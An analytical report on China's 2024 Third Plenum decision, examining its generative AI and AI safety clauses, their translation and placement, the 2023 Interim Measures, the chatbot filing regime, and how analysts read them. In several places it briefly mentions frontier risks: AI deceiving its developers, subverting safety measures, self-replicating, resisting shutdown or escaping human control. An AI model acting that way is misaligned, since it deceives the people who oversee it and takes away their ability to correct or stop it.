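# China's 2024 Third Plenum Clause on Generative AI, and What It Says About AI Safety

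## What do the two clauses say, and where do they stand in the decision?

On 18 July 2024 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party adopted a five-year programme of reforms. The programme covers subjects ranging from taxes and land to the armed forces, and it mentions artificial intelligence four times. Two of those mentions are short instructions on how to govern the technology, totalling 28 Chinese characters. The generative AI clause calls for better mechanisms for "developing and managing" systems that produce text, pictures or other content, such as chatbots and image generators. The safety clause calls for a system of oversight to make AI safe.

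Analysts abroad have put a good deal of weight on the few words in these clauses and on where they appear in the decision. Kevin Xu, in his newsletter Interconnected (2024), read the generative AI clause as a sign that the government sees the technology as a threat to manage. Bit Wise's ChinaTalk newsletter post, *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who saw the safety clause as the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the Party's top leaders.

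### The meeting and its decision

The Party holds a National Congress every five years, and the Congress forms a new Central Committee. The 20th Central Committee had 205 full members and 171 alternates, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China's third plenums have reshaped its economy*. A plenum is a meeting of the whole committee, and a typical five-year cycle has seven, according to Dang's *China's Communist Party plenums*. The third usually deals with economic reform, as the China Studies Centre's *Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee* explains, and the most famous one, in 1978, began "reform and opening up", China's turn towards markets and foreign trade. The 2024 Third Plenum, held on 15–18 July, was the third plenum of the 20th Central Committee.

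Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, headed the group that drafted the decision. According to his *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee*, the group first met on 8 December 2023, sent a draft to selected Party members and outsiders in May 2024, received 1,911 suggestions and made 221 changes. The Central Committee adopted the text on 18 July. The next day, Tang Fangyu of the Party's Central Policy Research Office told a press conference that it contained 15 parts, 60 numbered items and more than 300 reform measures, according to Science and Technology Daily's *紧紧围绕推进中国式现代化进一步全面深化改革* (2024). China Daily (2024) reported its publication on 21 July. Xu puts the length at 22,000 characters.

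English sources call the document either a "resolution" or a "decision". The Party's own translators chose "resolution" for the official English text, the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024). *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), by NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, uses "decision" because it is the more common translation of 决定, the word in the Chinese title, while "resolution" usually translates a different word, 决议.

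The decision is a Party document, not a law. In its closing items, the Central Committee made Party committees at every level responsible for carrying out the reforms. It also promised to have a department put in charge of each measure and to inspect the results of the major ones. That gives the decision real force inside the Party, whose members run the state, but companies and citizens face no new legal duty until a state body writes one. The day after the plenum, the Party group that leads the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, met to study what it called a "programmatic document". Shen Chunyao, who directs the Standing Committee's legislative affairs commission, said that many of the measures would require laws to be passed, amended or repealed. The Council on Geostrategy's *Understanding Xi Jinping's 'reform and opening up'* says that a plenum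 generally gives the direction of policy, and the detail comes in annual and five-year plans.

NPC Observer found that the decision names seven laws to write or revise, none of them about AI. They cover private business, finance, ethnic unity, the environment, the oversight powers of people's congresses, the supervision of officials and cross-border corruption. Neither AI clause comes with a responsible ministry or a measurable target. Their only deadline is the one set for every task in the document, 2029, when the People's Republic turns 80.

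### The wording

The generative AI clause reads 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制, in the official English "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". The safety clause reads 建立人工智能安全监管制度, officially "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Word by word:

| Clause | Chinese | Plain sense | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 完善 | improve, perfect | improve |
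| | 生成式人工智能 | generative artificial intelligence | generative artificial intelligence |
| | 发展和管理 | development and management | developing and managing |
| | 机制 | mechanism(s) | mechanisms |
| Safety | 建立 | establish, set up | institute |
| | 人工智能 | artificial intelligence | artificial intelligence |
| | 安全 (*anquan*) | safety or security | to ensure the safety of |
| | 监管 | oversight; supervision and regulation | oversight |
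| | 制度 | system(s), institution(s) | systems |

The difference between the two clauses' verbs is deliberate enough to be meaningful. One can only improve (完善) what already exists, whereas establishing (建立) something suggests that it does not exist yet. Tang drew much the same distinction at the press conference, where he used 完善 for those of the 300-odd measures that refine and upgrade earlier reforms and said that others are new. *Resolution puts forward important reform measures* (Mo, 2024) gives the same account in English. On this reading, the Central Committee considered in July 2024 that China already had mechanisms for generative AI but not yet an oversight system for AI safety.

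The second verb, "establish" (建立), can mean turning an occasional practice into a standing one. Item 33 of the decision, on legislation, uses the same verb and noun as the safety clause (建立 … 制度) to call for a system of reporting on how the constitution is enforced. Yet the NPC's Standing Committee had already published a first report of that kind earlier in 2024, so NPC Observer takes the new wording to mean that the reports could become regular and more formal. The safety clause is therefore compatible with China's having had some rules on AI safety before July 2024, as long as the drafters did not consider those rules a system.

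The word "improve" also calls for some caution, because a measure's appearance in the decision doesn't prove that it was new. Xi had reportedly told the drafters to leave out reforms that the central authorities had already ordered and that were under way. NPC Observer found that some were included anyway, at least among those concerning the legislature.

The generative AI clause joins "development" to "management" and puts both under the same mechanisms. In the Chinese, both words are nouns with no subject, so the clause doesn't specify who develops and who manages. The official English turns them into verbs, "developing and managing", which can sound as though one body does both.

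The clauses also end with different nouns, one with 机制 and the other with 制度. A 机制 is a working arrangement through which the bodies concerned get something done, while a 制度 is more formal, a standing set of rules or an institution. The boundary is not sharp, but Party usage distinguishes the two. Tang listed 机制 and 制度 separately when describing the measures as a whole, and Mo's English has "mechanisms" for one and "systems" for the other. Bloomberg's summary of the decision used "system" for both, so English readers could not tell that the Chinese terms differed.

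监管 is a contraction of 监督管理, "supervision and management", and is the ordinary word for what a financial or food regulator does. "Oversight" in English can mean little more than keeping watch, but the Chinese word also covers making and enforcing rules, which is why other translators have written "supervision" or "regulatory" in the same place. Chinese nouns do not mark number, so "systems" in the official English could as well be "a system". "To ensure" has no counterpart in the Chinese, which strings four nouns together: artificial intelligence, *anquan*, oversight, system.

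### The position of the two clauses

The decision's items have the same numbers in Chinese and in English. The generative AI clause is in item 40, "Improving the system for comprehensive cyberspace governance". It is in the tenth part of the decision, which covers the cultural sector, along with items on ideological work (38), cultural services and products (39), and China's communication with the outside world (41).

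Item 40 has three sentences below its heading, and the second is the generative AI clause. The first, on internet management, proposes merging the functions of building up and managing online content, and putting news publicity and online public opinion under integrated management. (The official English version translates 新闻宣传, "news publicity" or "news propaganda", as "media communication".) The third covers the rule of law in cyberspace, the long-term governance of the online environment and the protection of minors.

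In English, item 40 refers first to "online content development and management" and then to "developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". The repetition comes partly from the translation. The Chinese text uses 管理 ("management") in both places, but it uses 建设 ("building" or "construction") for online content and 发展, the usual word for growth and economic development, for generative AI.

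Two parts of the decision, on people's wellbeing and on the environment, lie between that passage and the safety clause. The safety clause is in item 51, on public security governance, which belongs to the thirteenth part, on national security. The other three items in that part cover the national security system (50), social governance (52) and security in foreign affairs (53). Item 51 begins with major public emergencies, the command of emergency response and disaster relief, and goes on to accidents at work, food and drugs, and biological risks, so "public security" here has little to do with the police. The first half of the item's final sentence calls for strengthening the cybersecurity system, and the second half is the safety clause. Neither AI clause refers to the other.

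The decision's other two mentions of AI are not about restraining it. Item 8, on what the Party calls "new quality productive forces" (growth that comes from advanced technology), lists AI among eight strategic industries, including biomedicine and quantum technology, and would improve the policies and governance that promote them. Item 28, on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and cooperation abroad, names AI among the fields in which China wants more multilateral platforms for cooperation. Bit Wise sets out all four passages in both languages and remarks that AI is not a central focus of the document. The word "generative" occurs only in item 40, while the other three passages, including the safety clause, refer simply to artificial intelligence.

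### Safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to say "safety" when the worry is accident or unintended harm, and "security" when somebody means to do the harm. People who work on AI draw the distinction more sharply. To many Western researchers, "AI safety" is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including by escaping human control, while "AI security" more often suggests hackers, stolen models or threats to the state. *Anquan* covers all of these. It is also part of the Chinese term for content security, which means keeping politically or legally forbidden material out of an AI system's output.

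The neighbouring word usually determines how *anquan* is translated. Item 51 uses the term seven times, including in its heading. The translators wrote "safety" for food and drugs and for accidents at work, but "cybersecurity" for networks. They used "public security" in the heading, though "public safety" would have suited the contents at least as well. They translated 生物安全, literally "biological *anquan*", as "biosafety and biosecurity". For artificial intelligence they chose "safety", though nothing in the phrase 人工智能安全 itself required it.

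Other translations vary between "safety" and "security". Bloomberg reported on the day of publication that China would set up an "AI security supervision system". The Party's study guide, which explains the decision to members through questions and answers, covers the safety clause in question 97. An English version appears in *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a set of excerpts from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It uses "a regulatory system for AI safety" in the question's title, but the first line of the answer quotes the clause as "We must establish an AI security regulatory system". In Chinese, both lines contain the same phrase, 建立人工智能安全监管制度.

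The same answer also mentions the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom held in 2023. The study guide uses a normal Chinese translation of the name, 人工智能安全峰会, which the CSIS version translates back into English as the "AI Security Summit".

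## What does "developing and managing" generative AI mean in practice?

When the Central Committee called for better mechanisms, China already had rules that covered both development and management. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, and six other central bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 10 July 2023, effective 15 August. "Management" (管理) is in the title, "development" (发展) is in the heading of the second chapter, and in Article 16 the regulators promised to "improve" (完善) their supervision methods to suit innovation. The generative AI clause contains the same three words and reads like an instruction to continue that work.

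The pairing came from the Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Party, which in April 2023 called for attention to developing general AI and to guarding against risk. In their official answers to reporters, the regulators listed that call first among their reasons for the Interim Measures. The CAC had published a draft on 11 April, before the Politburo met, and the regulators added most of the passages on promotion afterwards. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, attribute the additions to comments from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime and from state research institutes. The timing suggests that the Politburo's call also influenced them.

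### Promotion and control in the Interim Measures

Article 3 gives development and *anquan* equal weight and provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision, graded by type of service. Articles 5 and 6 encourage the use of generative AI in every industry, the development of domestic algorithms and chips, the sharing of computing power, and the opening of public data for training, but set no budget or target. Sun and Zeng expect bodies other than the CAC, such as the science and industry ministries, to do the promotion.

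The controls are more specific. Article 4 puts content security first among the duties. Providers and users must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate material that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, damages the national image, or promotes separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography. They also must not generate "false and harmful information". The rest of the article covers discrimination, intellectual property, unfair competition, privacy and accuracy. A provider that finds illegal output must take steps such as stopping it, removing it or retraining the model, and must report it to the authorities.

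All of this applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there, so a bank can run a model for its own staff without following the Interim Measures. The April draft had no such exemption, according to *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023).

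The draft was stricter in other ways. It required both training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. The final text only requires providers to take effective measures to improve the quality of their data and the accuracy of their outputs. The regulators also dropped a duty to collect users' real names and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). They also removed a rule that gave providers three months to prevent illegal output from recurring.

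The loss of the fine matters less than it seems to, because Article 21 subjects violations to penalties under the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The final text is also tougher than the draft in a few places. Sun and Zeng point out that Article 4 now binds users too, and that inspectors can ask for data and technical help as well as explanations.

### How a chatbot gets permission

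The draft would have required a security assessment of every public service. Article 17 limits this to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning those that could sway opinion or help people organise. China has two procedures for these services, though English sources tend to call the process "registration". A company that offers its own model must file (备案) with the national CAC, while one whose app only calls a model that already has a filing must register (登记) with the local office.

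A company seeking a filing has to assess its own system against the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). This national standard lists 31 risks and sets out tests for them.

The company first samples each source of its training data and drops any in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, its staff check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, at least 98% of which must pass.

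The company then writes at least 2,000 questions to test the model, covering all 31 risks. Each risk involving politics, other forbidden content or discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of every listed risk. The company also builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly.

Two further sets of questions, at least 500 in each, test when the model refuses to answer. It should refuse the questions in the first set and answer those in the second, which include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

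According to Guangzhou's guide for applicants, the application then goes to the provincial internet office, which passes it to the national CAC, and the CAC publishes a number for each successful filing. The operator must display the model's name and number to users, keep monitoring the service, and assess the model again after any important update.

Specialists have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Current practice is closer to Sheehan's view. The CAC can take down public services that lack a filing, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). In December 2026 the public security ministry's cybersecurity bureau called filing an entry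 procedure and "not proof of safety", in a statement carried by Yicai, a financial news outlet. The bureau also warned app makers that a filing for the underlying model does not excuse them from their own registration and assessment.

### Was Beijing only managing a threat?

Writing in Interconnected the week after the Third Plenum, Kevin Xu read the clause as almost entirely about management. He took the single mention of generative AI, in the part on culture, as a clear sign that it was a low priority. His explanation was that a language model's output is probabilistic, so no developer can prove in advance what a chatbot will produce, which is a problem for a government that wants full control of public discourse. In January 2024, he had argued that officials saw generative AI as "soft tech", like gaming and social media.

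Xu expected the government to "wait and see" rather than crack down, and to support generative AI if somebody showed that it could speed up "hard tech" such as robotics and advanced manufacturing.

The clause's wording fits poorly with the first half of this reading, because "development" comes before "management". Xu quotes the word "development" without explaining it. The Interim Measures had already given it some content, in chips, computing power and data, so it is hard to dismiss as a stock phrase. The single mention is also weaker evidence than it looks, because generative AI is a large part of the AI industry that item 8 promotes. Xu knew of the other mentions but treated generative AI as a separate case.

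His point about the clause's position is stronger. The drafters put the clause with internet management and public opinion when they could have put it with industrial policy. But the CAC leads on generative AI, and its work would normally appear in that section anyway. The clause's position is therefore good evidence of who would manage generative AI and what worried them most, but much weaker evidence of how highly the leadership valued the technology.

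In an interview on 12 August 2024, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, explained how he meant to carry out the decision. According to Xinhua's *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024), he called for promoting generative AI through home-grown chips and algorithm frameworks, better Chinese-language training data, and wider use in manufacturing, farming, education and health care. He also promised a simpler filing procedure and lower compliance costs. To control the technology, he wanted companies to tighten their self-assessment and prevent personal data leaks, false information and intellectual property breaches. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, adds that he planned standards for safety testing and emergency response.

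A regulator speaking to the state news agency has reason to sound friendly to business, but some of the promises have since come true. By February 2026, officials in Beijing had cut the average filing time there to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The number of approved services has also risen quickly. Cui (2025) gives the CAC's early figures, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) has those for 2025, and the latest are in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

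| Date | Services with a national filing | Apps with a local registration |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The table counts only successful applications. The CAC does not list the ones it turned down, so the table can't show how strict the process is, but it does show that filing has not kept new services off the market. *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) reports that China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

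National policy has moved further from "wait and see". In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and public services. It targets more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues the programme. Both documents cover more than generative AI, but much of what they promote is chatbots and agents built on language models.

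Xi, too, seems less worried than Xu's reading suggests. Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* summarises his November 2025 speech to the Politburo about governing the internet. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which published a translation, judged that he saw AI more as a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet.

Xu was right that the clause is part of controlling what people read and see online. "Wait and see" may have been a fair description in July 2024, but it no longer was by the following summer. His condition for state support, that generative AI prove useful to industry, is close to the aim of AI Plus.

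### What regulators have done since July 2024

Much of the work since the Third Plenum has extended existing rules, which is consistent with the verb "improve" in the clause. One example is the national standard used for self-assessment. It followed a February 2024 technical document in which, according to CSET, Chinese standards officials had already named more than 30 risks. The final standard, issued in April 2025 and in force since 1 November 2025, has more detail on copyright and personal data. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it. It is formally a recommended standard, and CSET doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

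Labelling has a similar history. The Interim Measures already required labels on generated images and video. In September 2024 the CAC published draft rules that covered both visible and hidden labels and gave new duties to platforms that distribute the content. The final rules took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory technical standard described in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Providers must now put a visible label on AI-made content and a hidden one in the file's metadata, so that investigators can trace its source.

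Compliance is uneven. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that in late 2025 the CAC was taking action against missing labels and the use of AI to impersonate public figures in sales broadcasts. Zhong (2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, found plenty of unlabelled AI content in short videos, illustrated posts and live streams a year after the rules took effect.

The CAC has also acted directly against AI products. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI misuse, it dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million items of illegal information, according to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree.

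The main new rules of 2026 are for AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The CAC and four other departments issued them on 10 April, and they took effect on 15 July. Providers must manage safety from a service's launch to its closure and may not give records of users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). Chambers adds that a companion service must undergo a security assessment once it reaches thresholds such as one million registered users. The first filing for such a service appeared in the CAC's notice for September and October 2026.

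China is now taking some of this work abroad. In November 2026, Xinhua reported that China had drafted, with several other countries, a proposed international standard on managing the risks of generative AI. The risks named were deepfakes and model "poisoning", which usually means corrupting the data a model learns from.

### Content security and frontier AI risks

The filing system centres on content security. Of the 31 risks in the national standard, eight are classed as violations of socialist values, which include subversion, separatism, pornography and false information. Nine more concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial offences, harm to individuals' rights or health, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. CSET's introduction to the draft standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative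 Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, describes its main purpose as stopping AI systems from generating content that the Party finds objectionable. The labelling rules deal more with deception and tracing, and the companion rules with users' welfare and data.

None of the 31 is a frontier AI risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable systems, such as loss of human control or help with building weapons. A few provisions are related to such risks. Developers must check their models for hidden backdoors and take extra precautions when a service runs critical infrastructure or automatic controls. Instructions for making a weapon might count as "other content prohibited by laws", so a model that gave them could fail its test. But the test checks what a chatbot tells the public, not whether a model could plan an attack, deceive its developers or resist being shut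 down.

The exemption for systems not offered to the public leaves a larger gap. A laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally for months without a filing under the Interim Measures, even though a model that escaped its developers' control could do serious damage before it was released.

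## Does the safety clause refer to the dangers that Western researchers call AI safety?

The safety clause is broad enough to cover loss of human control over AI, or AI helping people build weapons, but neither the decision nor the Party's official explanation mentions these dangers. Analysts have had to infer the clause's meaning from its position in the decision, later Party publications and what they know of Xi Jinping's views. Its position suggests that the drafters saw AI as a hazard to the public, and not only as a source of forbidden content, but doesn't show which hazards they had in mind.

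### The argument from position

Matt Sheehan made the most careful case for something close to the Western meaning in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, published at the end of August 2024. The clause comes after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and the monitoring of biological risks, so he inferred that the drafters meant large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or public health emergencies. He was confident that they did not mean the content that generative AI produces, because the decision deals with that in a separate section. He left open which specific threats they meant and what kind of oversight they wanted.

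Sheehan saw this as a change. Senior leaders had said for years that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", but he took the phrase to mean national security and China's own control of the technology, rather than whether the systems themselves would work as intended.

Sheehan went further in September, in an interview with Alex Colville of the China Media Project, *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024). He said that no Party document of such high rank had previously referred to AI safety in the sense of public safety. He also said that the concept would not cover deepfakes, and that in policy documents it referred "quite specifically" to AI escaping human control or to catastrophic risks from the most powerful models.

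That last claim is stronger than what he wrote in his August article, where he called the risks unclear, and it doesn't fit Chinese usage at the time. Ten days before the interview appeared, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published a framework with the same phrase, 人工智能安全, in its title. The framework covered deepfakes as well as loss of control.

The clause's position is good evidence that it isn't only about content. The drafters put generative AI in an item on online content, then wrote a separate clause about AI in general eleven items later. But its position is much weaker evidence that they were thinking of catastrophes. Item 51 also covers food, drugs and accidents at work, where much of the harm is small in scale and regulators deal with it product by product. A similar oversight system for AI could cover only products such as faulty medical software and self-driving cars,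 and never include tests of whether a model might escape human control.

The drafters put the safety clause in the same sentence as a call for a stronger cybersecurity system, so they may have been thinking partly of hacked or sabotaged AI. Sheehan mentions the cybersecurity passage but says only that it is vague.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, interprets the clause's position much as Sheehan does, placing AI safety among national security and public safety concerns, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. It also notes that the official English translation uses "safety", whereas the translators of some earlier documents wrote "security". That choice is some evidence of how the Party wanted foreigners to read the clause, but weaker evidence of what the drafters meant, because they wrote *anquan*, which can mean either.

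In *AI Policy in China*, a talk for Concordia AI later in 2024, Kwan Yee Ng called the clause one of the strongest public signals that people at the top of the Chinese system were worried about AI safety. She pointed to the document's rank, since the results of a plenum are among the most authoritative guides to what the leadership thinks, but added that it remained to be seen how officials would carry out the instruction. A document's rank shows that its contents matter but can't settle what an ambiguous word means, and for that Ng relied partly on the study guide.

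### Question 97 of the study guide

The study guide is more direct evidence than the clause's position, because its compilers wrote it to explain the clause. Question 97, which CSIS gives in Chinese and English, asks why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety. The answer gives three reasons: the speed of AI development, the needs of "high-quality development", and China's wish to take part in and lead global AI governance.

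On the speed of development, the compilers write that "general AI", represented by large models and generative AI, has made a breakthrough. They warn that AI may change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, infringe privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. The Chinese list ends with 等, roughly "and so on", so these are only examples, but none of them is a frontier AI risk. The compilers don't mention forbidden content either, which supports Sheehan's view that the clause is not mainly about censorship.

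The passage on high-quality development is the sternest. It calls for China to learn from past cases of "development first, governance later" and to govern AI while developing it. It rejects 粗放增长 (an economist's term for crude growth that comes from using more and more inputs) pursued at the expense of safety. It also warns of risks that are hard to foresee and calls on regulators to look for loopholes and blind spots in every "disruptive innovation". People worried about losing control of AI and people worried about unemployment could both agree with all of this.

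Ng drew attention to the call for "forward-looking prevention", but the study guide recommends much the same approach for other dangers. In question 95, on national security risks in general, it says officials should move from reacting afterwards to warning in advance.

On global governance, the compilers cite American AI safety standards, European regulation and Britain's 2023 summit as signs that other countries take the matter seriously. The summit is the closest they come to discussing frontier AI risks, the focus of the declaration that China and others signed there. They also oppose "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), a phrase for American restrictions on key technologies, and ask countries to share more technology. Part of their case for regulating AI, then, is that it would strengthen China's voice abroad.

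The compilers could easily have mentioned loss of control. They praise the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, but their summary leaves out its call to keep AI under human control, which Sheehan notes. The summary covers only putting people first, using AI for good, equality, mutual benefit and human rights. The subject was not taboo, since Xinhua published an article about the risk of AI agents deceiving people, subverting safety measures and escaping human control on 17 July 2024, the day before the Central Committee adopted the decision, according to AI Safety in China.

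The compilers may have focused on jobs and privacy because the book is for Party members studying the whole decision, most of whom would find these concerns easier to grasp than a model that resists being shut down. Even so, anyone who cites question 97 as proof of concern about frontier AI risks is relying on its general language about prevention, since the compilers name none of those risks.

An article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, points more towards the Western meaning. According to Sheehan, whose translation is quoted here, its author stressed the safety risks of large models, called for research into "frontier safety technology", and wanted advanced technologies for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". Sheehan thought this much closer to Western discussions of AI safety than the official explanation, but judged that the two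 together gave a mixed picture.

The article shows that, within weeks of the plenum, the Party's main newspaper was willing to connect AI safety with the most capable models. But the phrases Sheehan quotes are less specific than his description of them. In them, "frontier" describes the technology for making AI safe, not the danger, and "controllability" is close to the old slogan that he had taken to mean China's control over its own technology. An opinion article also carries less authority than a book the Party issued to explain the decision.

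### Did Xi edit the official explanation?

Some analysts have treated question 97 as evidence of what Xi himself believes, so it matters who wrote it. The best-known example is The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024), where a "doomer" is someone who thinks unchecked AI threatens humanity's existence.

The Economist described a split among China's elite. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award for computer science, had said in July that AI posed a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons, and several other prominent scientists had also warned of danger. The science ministry and the state's economic planners wanted faster development, and most security officials were more afraid of falling behind America. The magazine thought the outcome would depend on Xi. As evidence of his views, it cited a letter he sent to Yao in June, the decision itself, and the study guide, "which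 he is said to have personally edited".

Xi's letter to Yao is little evidence of what the clause means. The Economist wrote that Xi praised Yao's work on AI, while Sheehan told Colville that Xi was congratulating Yao on 20 years of work in China. Neither said that Xi wrote anything about danger. The magazine also assumed that "AI safety" in the decision meant the technology's potential to endanger humans, which is the point in dispute.

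The Economist also made the study guide sound more dramatic than it is. In its account, the guide says AI must always be controllable because it will determine "the fate of all mankind". Those two ideas are in different paragraphs of the Chinese text. The compilers mention humanity's fate at the start of the passage on global governance, then say that all countries care about regulating AI. "Controllable" comes from the old slogan, which they repeat at the end of the previous paragraph. The magazine's "uninhibited growth" is also a strong translation of 粗放增长, which CSIS translates as "extensive growth".

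Ng likewise said that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership, had co-edited the official study materials. She was evidently describing question 97, since her summary matches it even in the favourable mentions of European legislation and American standards.

CSIS, however, credits the book to teams at two publishing houses, Study Press and the Party Building Books Publishing House. The first belongs to the Party's Propaganda Department and the second to its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. Concordia AI's written review of 2024 cites the study guide without naming Xi as an editor.

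A reader could have confused several books. Xinhua's *CPC plenum documents, study guides released* (2024) reports that three publishers launched five on 24 July, including booklets of the decision and the communiqué. CSIS's *Guidebook on the Resolution of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) Central Committee* describes a separate guidebook of essays by ministers and State Councillors, who are senior members of the cabinet. These writers rank higher than the compilers of the 100 questions, so a reader who confused the two books would give question 97 too much authority. But CSIS doesn't name Xi as the guidebook's editor, and Xinhua names no editor for any of the five books.

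Another possible source of the mistake is the decision itself. Xi led its drafting group together with Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, all members of the Standing Committee, according to Hutong Research (2024), a consultancy. Ng's description of the editors would fit that group, so somebody may have taken a description of the decision's drafters and applied it to the editors of the book that explains it.

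The best evidence therefore suggests that the publishers' teams compiled question 97. The origin of the story about Xi is less certain. Even if he had formally been named an editor, that would not show that he chose the wording of one answer among more than a hundred. Question 97 is good evidence of how the Party wanted its members to understand the safety clause, but it can't show what Xi personally fears.

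The speech Xi gave in April 2025, at the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018, is better evidence for that. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the official summary, shows Xi stressing China's need for superiority in AI and for better domestic chips and software. He also called for new laws and for monitoring the technology's risks.

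Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* calls the safety clause vague by comparison. It reports that the speech was the first time the Chinese government had spoken of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk thought Xi's remarks might go further on safety than anything he had said before.

Xi asked for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, similar to the measures item 51 had prescribed for disasters and biological risks. His later use of the language of public emergencies for AI gives some support to Sheehan's argument from position.

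### Reading the two clauses as one

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, linked the two clauses in September 2024. In an article on the new TC260 framework, Colville quoted the generative AI clause and then wrote that the plan for an AI safety system was "in line with this goal". The decision itself does not link them. Colville also used the framework to show what the safety system might look like, and at one point referred to the framework and the system as if they were the same thing.

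Colville reported the framework's warning that AI might one day compete with humans for control. But he called it the "final flourish" on a long list, and treated crime, leaked state secrets, misinformation and discrimination as the more practical concerns. Much of his article is about harmful output, including threats to "ideological security". He mentions that he and his colleagues got an iFLYTEK model to hallucinate about the Tiananmen massacre. The interview in which Sheehan separated public safety from content safety appeared on the same website later that month.

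Treating the two clauses as one can lead readers to opposite mistakes. Kevin Xu's argument that Beijing wanted to control what chatbots say is partly persuasive for the generative AI clause, but extending it to the safety clause would make all of China's talk of AI safety look like censorship. A more sympathetic reader could instead count the growing number of filed chatbots as proof of AI safety oversight, even though the filing standard lists no frontier AI risks.

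The difference between "improve" and "establish" disappears too, along with the suggestion that the drafters thought the existing chatbot rules were not enough. The safety clause is also broader, since its wording does not exempt models that a laboratory uses only internally.

The two subjects do overlap, however. Question 97 gives large models and generative AI as reasons for the safety clause. According to Ng, TC260's February 2024 technical document on chatbots had already advised companies to pay attention to long-term frontier AI risks such as deception, self-replication and misuse for cyber, biological or chemical weapons. But the document contained no concrete tests for these risks, and the committee left them out of its first draft of the national standard that May.

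Ng argued that regulators could still add such tests to the assessments already required of companies. A developer filing a chatbot might then have to check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the CAC had flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI. The officials who enforce the content rules may therefore also carry out part of the safety clause, using a procedure they designed for chatbots.

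## Has China built the AI safety oversight that the decision called for?

China has built some of the oversight the decision called for. By December 2026 it had an association of experts on frontier AI risks, a national framework that names those risks, and public statements from Xi about keeping AI under human control. As far as the public record shows, it had no binding rule requiring developers to test their models for these risks. The decision set a deadline of 2029, so the work isn't late.

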